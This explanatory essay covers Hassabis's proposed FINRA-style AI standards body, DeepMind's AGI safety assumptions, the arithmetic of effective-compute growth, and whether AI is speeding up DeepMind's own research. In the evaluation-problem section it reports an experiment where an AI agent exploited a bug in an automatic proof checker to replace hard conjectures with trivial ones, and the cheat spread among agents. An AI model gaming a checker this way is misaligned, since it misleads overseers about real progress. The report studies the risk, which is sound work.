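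In his July essay, Hassabis proposes a US standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the funding, and independent experts would sit on the board. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as a frontier model, wherever it was made and whether it was open or closed. Labs would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and it could coordinate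 a slowdown among the frontier labs if necessary.

Hassabis wanted the proposed watchdog to start work before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In June an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". He had also become more impatient since May, when The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reported that he wanted more international coordination within five to ten years, although he expected AGI in about four.

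In October he told a summit in Dublin that governments had to balance regulating AI against seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). This was consistent with his position in July, when he asked for rules that promote both innovation and responsibility. At the same summit he called the year's hacking incidents involving AI "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could follow within a year or two if security did not catch up, as The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports.

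Most of these views are consistent. If no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, Hassabis can want a slower path while helping to lead one of the fastest labs, and a body that coordinates a slowdown is the obvious remedy. Quarterly updates would also address his complaint that regulation goes out of date. But he doesn't say who would order a slowdown or on what evidence. The US could keep a foreign model out of its market but could not stop a Chinese lab from training the next one, so the plan does more to address the race between American companies than the race between countries.

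It also does little about the upheaval the Industrial Revolution comparison describes. A model could pass every test for cyberattacks, bioweapons and deception and still put millions of people out of work. Hassabis looks to economists and philosophers for help with the economic and social questions, and he has said the field needs another Keynes. In their essay introducing the DeepMind Institute, he, Legg and Manyika call for interdisciplinary thinking about what AGI will mean for humanity. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute as a forum for researchers from inside and outside Google. One of its first essays, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, evaluates eleven policies for managing the economic disruption. Governments would still have to choose among them, pass laws and set up agencies. In December 2025 Hassabis worried that five to ten years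 was not long to build the necessary institutions, and by October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years.

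## What does DeepMind's research say about the speed of AI progress?

In April 2025, when Hassabis still put AGI five to ten years away, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for keeping AGI from doing severe harm. They had to choose between safety methods with strong theoretical guarantees, which might not be ready in time, and rougher methods that engineers could use sooner. The right choice depends on how fast AI improves, so they stated their assumptions about the pace of progress.

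### What the safety plan assumes

Shah and colleagues focus on the kind of AI that exists now, large neural networks that learn through many small corrections. They see no fundamental obstacle that would stop such systems at human level. Even an AI that only matched people could do things people cannot if huge numbers of copies ran at high speed. Their plan relies partly on AI to oversee AI, because people struggle to supervise something more capable than themselves.

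"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security," a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, describes timelines as highly uncertain but calls it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Such a system would match the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, far above Legg's minimal AGI. "Plausible" is a weaker claim than a forecast, since even a 10 percent chance would be enough to justify preparing. Because powerful AI could arrive soon, the paper favors safeguards that a lab could quickly add to its existing training process.

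DeepMind researchers also find it plausible that progress will accelerate. Once AI systems automate research, they could produce more and better AI systems, which would do more research, in a "runaway positive feedback loop". A lab would then have little time to notice and fix a problem, so AI might have to take over some of the safety work too.

Their remaining assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that general capability does not jump sharply when inputs such as compute and research effort rise only a little. This limits how much capability changes per unit of input, but it sets no speed limit per year. If $C$ is capability, $x$ the inputs and $t$ time, then

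$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{dC}{dx}\cdot\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

Approximate continuity limits how much AI capability can rise for a given increase in inputs, but not how quickly inputs can grow. If each tenfold increase in inputs takes AI one step further, then AI advances one step a year when inputs grow tenfold a year. When they grow tenfold a month, it advances twelve steps a year, though no step is larger than before. A lab can still test its safeguards after each step, but at the faster pace, AI will have reached the next step by the time a month-long test ends.

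Hassabis's view of what is missing gives some reason to doubt this assumption. If AGI needs a breakthrough as important as the transformer, capability might jump when someone finds it, even if research effort has risen only gradually. But Genewein and colleagues point out that past gains in algorithms came largely from many small changes. They also cite evidence that some apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored. If a test counts only finished tasks, raising an agent's success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent lifts its score on twenty-step tasks from 12 to 82 percent, because errors compound.

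### Ten times a year

How fast the inputs are growing is easier to estimate than how fast capability will grow. Genewein and colleagues have revised their June report, and in a version that cites papers from as late as November they estimate the growth of effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, the industry invests about 2.5 times as much in hardware, and better algorithms do the work of three times as much hardware. Together that makes

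$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25,$$

which they round down to 10. At ten times a year, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in four years and ten billion-fold in ten.

The ten-year figure is very sensitive to the estimates behind it. Genewein and colleagues mention research that puts the gain from algorithms at six times a year instead of three. Over a decade, that change alone would make the total about a thousand times larger.

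Investment is the trend least likely to last. Growing 2.5 times a year for ten years would multiply spending by about 9,500. Starting from $100 billion a year, which is less than the largest technology companies now spend together, it would reach about $950 trillion a year, several times the world's annual economic output. If spending stayed flat while the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year, or about 3.4 million-fold in a decade. At the current rate, that growth would take six and a half years. Ten billion-fold growth is therefore hard to believe unless algorithms or chips start improving much faster, perhaps because AI is doing the research.

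Nobody knows how much more capable AI would become as effective compute grows. Each further gain in ability might take ten times as much effective compute as the last, in which case exponential growth in compute would bring only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues also consider that new abilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, which would make progress exponential. They do not settle the question, though they note that AI has recently been mastering benchmarks at an accelerating rate.

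Even if individual models stopped improving, more compute could still matter a great deal. If the first AGI were so expensive that its owner could run only 1,000 copies, five years of tenfold annual growth in compute would let the owner run 100 million copies of the same system, or a million copies working a hundred times as fast. Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups of copies would probably outperform people, at least in the amount of work they do. How much more intelligent a group would be than its members is an open question.

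### Exponential, hyperbolic or S-shaped

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the growth rate itself may change. A simple equation shows the possibilities:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x^{p}.$$

Here $x$ is effective compute, $k$ sets the initial pace, and $p$ depends on how much improvements in AI speed up research compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find. If the two effects balance, $p = 1$ and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If $p$ is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

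If $p$ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the last. With $p = 2$, each takes half as long. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hassabis uses the word in a much weaker sense, for the era around AGI.

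Nothing physical can grow without limit, so frictions would eventually bend either kind of growth into an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. It is hard to predict from the early part of the curve where growth will level off. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate at 1 percent of the ceiling is still 99 percent of what it would be with no ceiling.

Values of $p$ are almost as hard to distinguish in early data. At $p = 1.1$ each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last, and at $p = 0.9$ about 7 percent more. If the first doubling takes a year, $p = 1.1$ leads to a singularity in about 15 years and $p = 0.9$ never does, but after two or three doublings they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Genewein and colleagues make the same point qualitatively, arguing that small differences between competing accelerating and decelerating forces matter enormously in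 the long run but are hard to measure at the start.

An example in DeepMind's research compares the growing difficulty of research with the growth of computing power. Economists have estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If AI could do the researchers' work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would provide 18 times as many artificial researchers in about 15 months at the same cost, or somewhat longer without the growth in investment. A lab willing to take computers away from other work could do it in hours. This suggests that the growing difficulty of research would do little to slow progress, but only in the part of research that consists of thinking. Eighteen times as many researchers would still have to share the computers that run their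 experiments and wait for the results.

### Ways past AGI, and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues see four ways AI might get from AGI to ASI. Labs could keep scaling up compute, models and data. They could find a new paradigm, such as a different network design or training method. Many AGIs could work together as a company or a market does, with an AGI manager able to talk to all its staff at once. Or recursive self-improvement, the loop that Amodei expects, could lead to ASI.

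These can happen together and reinforce one another. Genewein and colleagues treat several of the abilities on Hassabis's list of gaps, such as continual learning and better memory, as extensions of the present paradigm rather than a new one, and many researchers are already working on them. They agree with him that some of these abilities are necessary for AGI, but their classification makes the remaining work look more like engineering than waiting for a discovery.

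DeepMind researchers use the term recursive self-improvement broadly, to include AI that writes better code or designs better chips, and AI that produces data from which the next model learns. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its underlying design. A third form is division of labor, in which specialized agents save resources that the group then uses to specialize further. Weak forms of recursive self-improvement already exist, since AI helps write research code and tune training runs.

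They list seven frictions, each with something that might offset it.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data run out | Simulations, self-play, AI-generated data |
| Resource demand | Money, chips or energy cannot keep up | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
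| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Groups of AIs, learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can reliably measure superhuman ability | AI that builds tests and helps human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

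The abstraction barrier is a version of the Einstein test. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If that is right, AI might have to discover new concepts by experimenting, at the pace of laboratory work. But the barrier would limit single systems more than groups, and it would not stop AI from making better use of existing human concepts.

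The evaluation problem is the most serious obstacle to recursive self-improvement, because the process needs a way to distinguish better results from worse ones. In one experiment, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that allowed it to replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheaters. Someone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have mistaken the cheating for rapid progress.

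Despite these frictions, Genewein and colleagues think it implausible that AI would stall exactly at human level, since several of the frictions would have to become hard limits at that point. They think it more likely that AI either levels off before AGI or passes fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, though they have low confidence in this. They cannot rule out a much faster explosion through self-improvement, and they write that ASI within "the next decade or two" cannot easily be dismissed. They also assume for the sake of argument that researchers will have solved AI safety well enough, and acknowledge that failure there could slow progress.

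This leads them to doubt that AGI would be a single step change for society. It may instead bring a series of transformations, as AI-enabled breakthroughs arrive in one field after another. Even if the best models stopped improving, falling costs could spread their abilities through the economy, which would be a transformation of its own. It would then be hard to say when Hassabis's decade of upheaval began or ended. If ten industrial revolutions came one after another, society would have to start adapting to each before it had finished adapting to the last, and there might be no calm period at the end in which to build the institutions he wants.

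### What DeepMind measured in October 2026

DeepMind has looked for signs that AI is already speeding up the lab's own work. It found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon, which DeepMind released in October along with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

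An index of this kind combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any single test. Genewein and colleagues recommend a version called benchmark stitching. Typically, researchers estimate an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, choosing the scores that best reproduce the actual test results. This can put old and new models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

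The trend also gives a model's lead in months. If the index rises by $r$ points a month, a model that scores $d$ points above the line is $d/r$ months ahead. With a rise of 0.1 points a month, for example, a model 0.3 points above the line would be three months ahead. A lead of a few months in one model is weak evidence of acceleration, because scores scatter around any trend. If later models stayed the same distance above the line, progress would have jumped once and then returned to its earlier rate, whereas a growing lead would mean that progress had sped up.

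The line could be straight even if AI contributed a lot. Suppose human researchers and additional compute raise the index by 1.2 points in one year. The next year research is harder and they add only 0.9, but AI adds another 0.3. The line stays straight, although AI now accounts for a quarter of the progress. Alternatively, AI might have contributed nothing, and rapid growth in compute might have kept the line rising. Because compute, research effort and the use of AI all grew together, the index can't show how much each contributed.

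A modest acceleration would also take time to show up. If AI progress sped up by 10 percent, models would be only about two and a half weeks ahead of the old trend after six months. DeepMind's result is therefore evidence against a large, sudden acceleration before October, but it provides little evidence about a small one.

DeepMind also measured how its engineers use AI. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and agents made the other 12 percent or so alone. These numbers are consistent with steady progress. If writing code takes up 30 percent of a research project and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast, because choosing ideas, running experiments and interpreting results still take as long as before. The count also doesn't show whether the changes agents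 made alone were mostly small repairs or included important work.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see AI's growing role in company research as a sign that full automation is coming. DeepMind's figures show why this is uncertain. AI can do more and more of the work while people remain the bottleneck, and the pace would rise sharply only once people stopped being the bottleneck.

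### Kavukcuoglu's claim

In late November, Kavukcuoglu seemed to contradict his lab's October findings when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that AI helps the lab's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find errors, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement process runs on its own. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would not fully give up human oversight.

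Both statements can be true, because AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, if it only makes up for research getting harder. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps people build its successors, which the October figures on code also show, while the index tested whether progress had become faster. The dates differ too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, three of them after Argon. But the models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they do not amount to four advances in capability.

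The explanations for Argon itself are harder to reconcile. In October DeepMind credited Argon's above-trend score to compute and organization, but if the recent gains Kavukcuoglu described include Argon's, he explained the same result differently. The two explanations partly overlap, since using AI to generate training data takes a lot of compute. Kavukcuoglu also credited Google's own chips and data centers with helping it stay competitive, according to 蕃新聞's *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the interview.

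Google has a commercial reason to emphasize self-improvement. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's enormous spending. In a safety report, DeepMind has a reason to play self-improvement down, because evidence of runaway progress would bring calls for stricter safeguards. The October findings still deserve more weight than Kavukcuoglu's account, because they include measurements and he gave no number for how much AI had contributed.

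To settle the matter, DeepMind would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. It could give teams with and without AI agents similar research projects and equal compute for experiments, then compare how long they took to reach the same improvement. It could also publish index scores for the later Gemini 4 models, along with the compute that went into each. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to look for scaling laws of recursive improvement, which would predict from early data how far the improvement will go before it levels off. Researchers would need data from several rounds of improvement to fit such laws, and by then much of the acceleration might already have happened.
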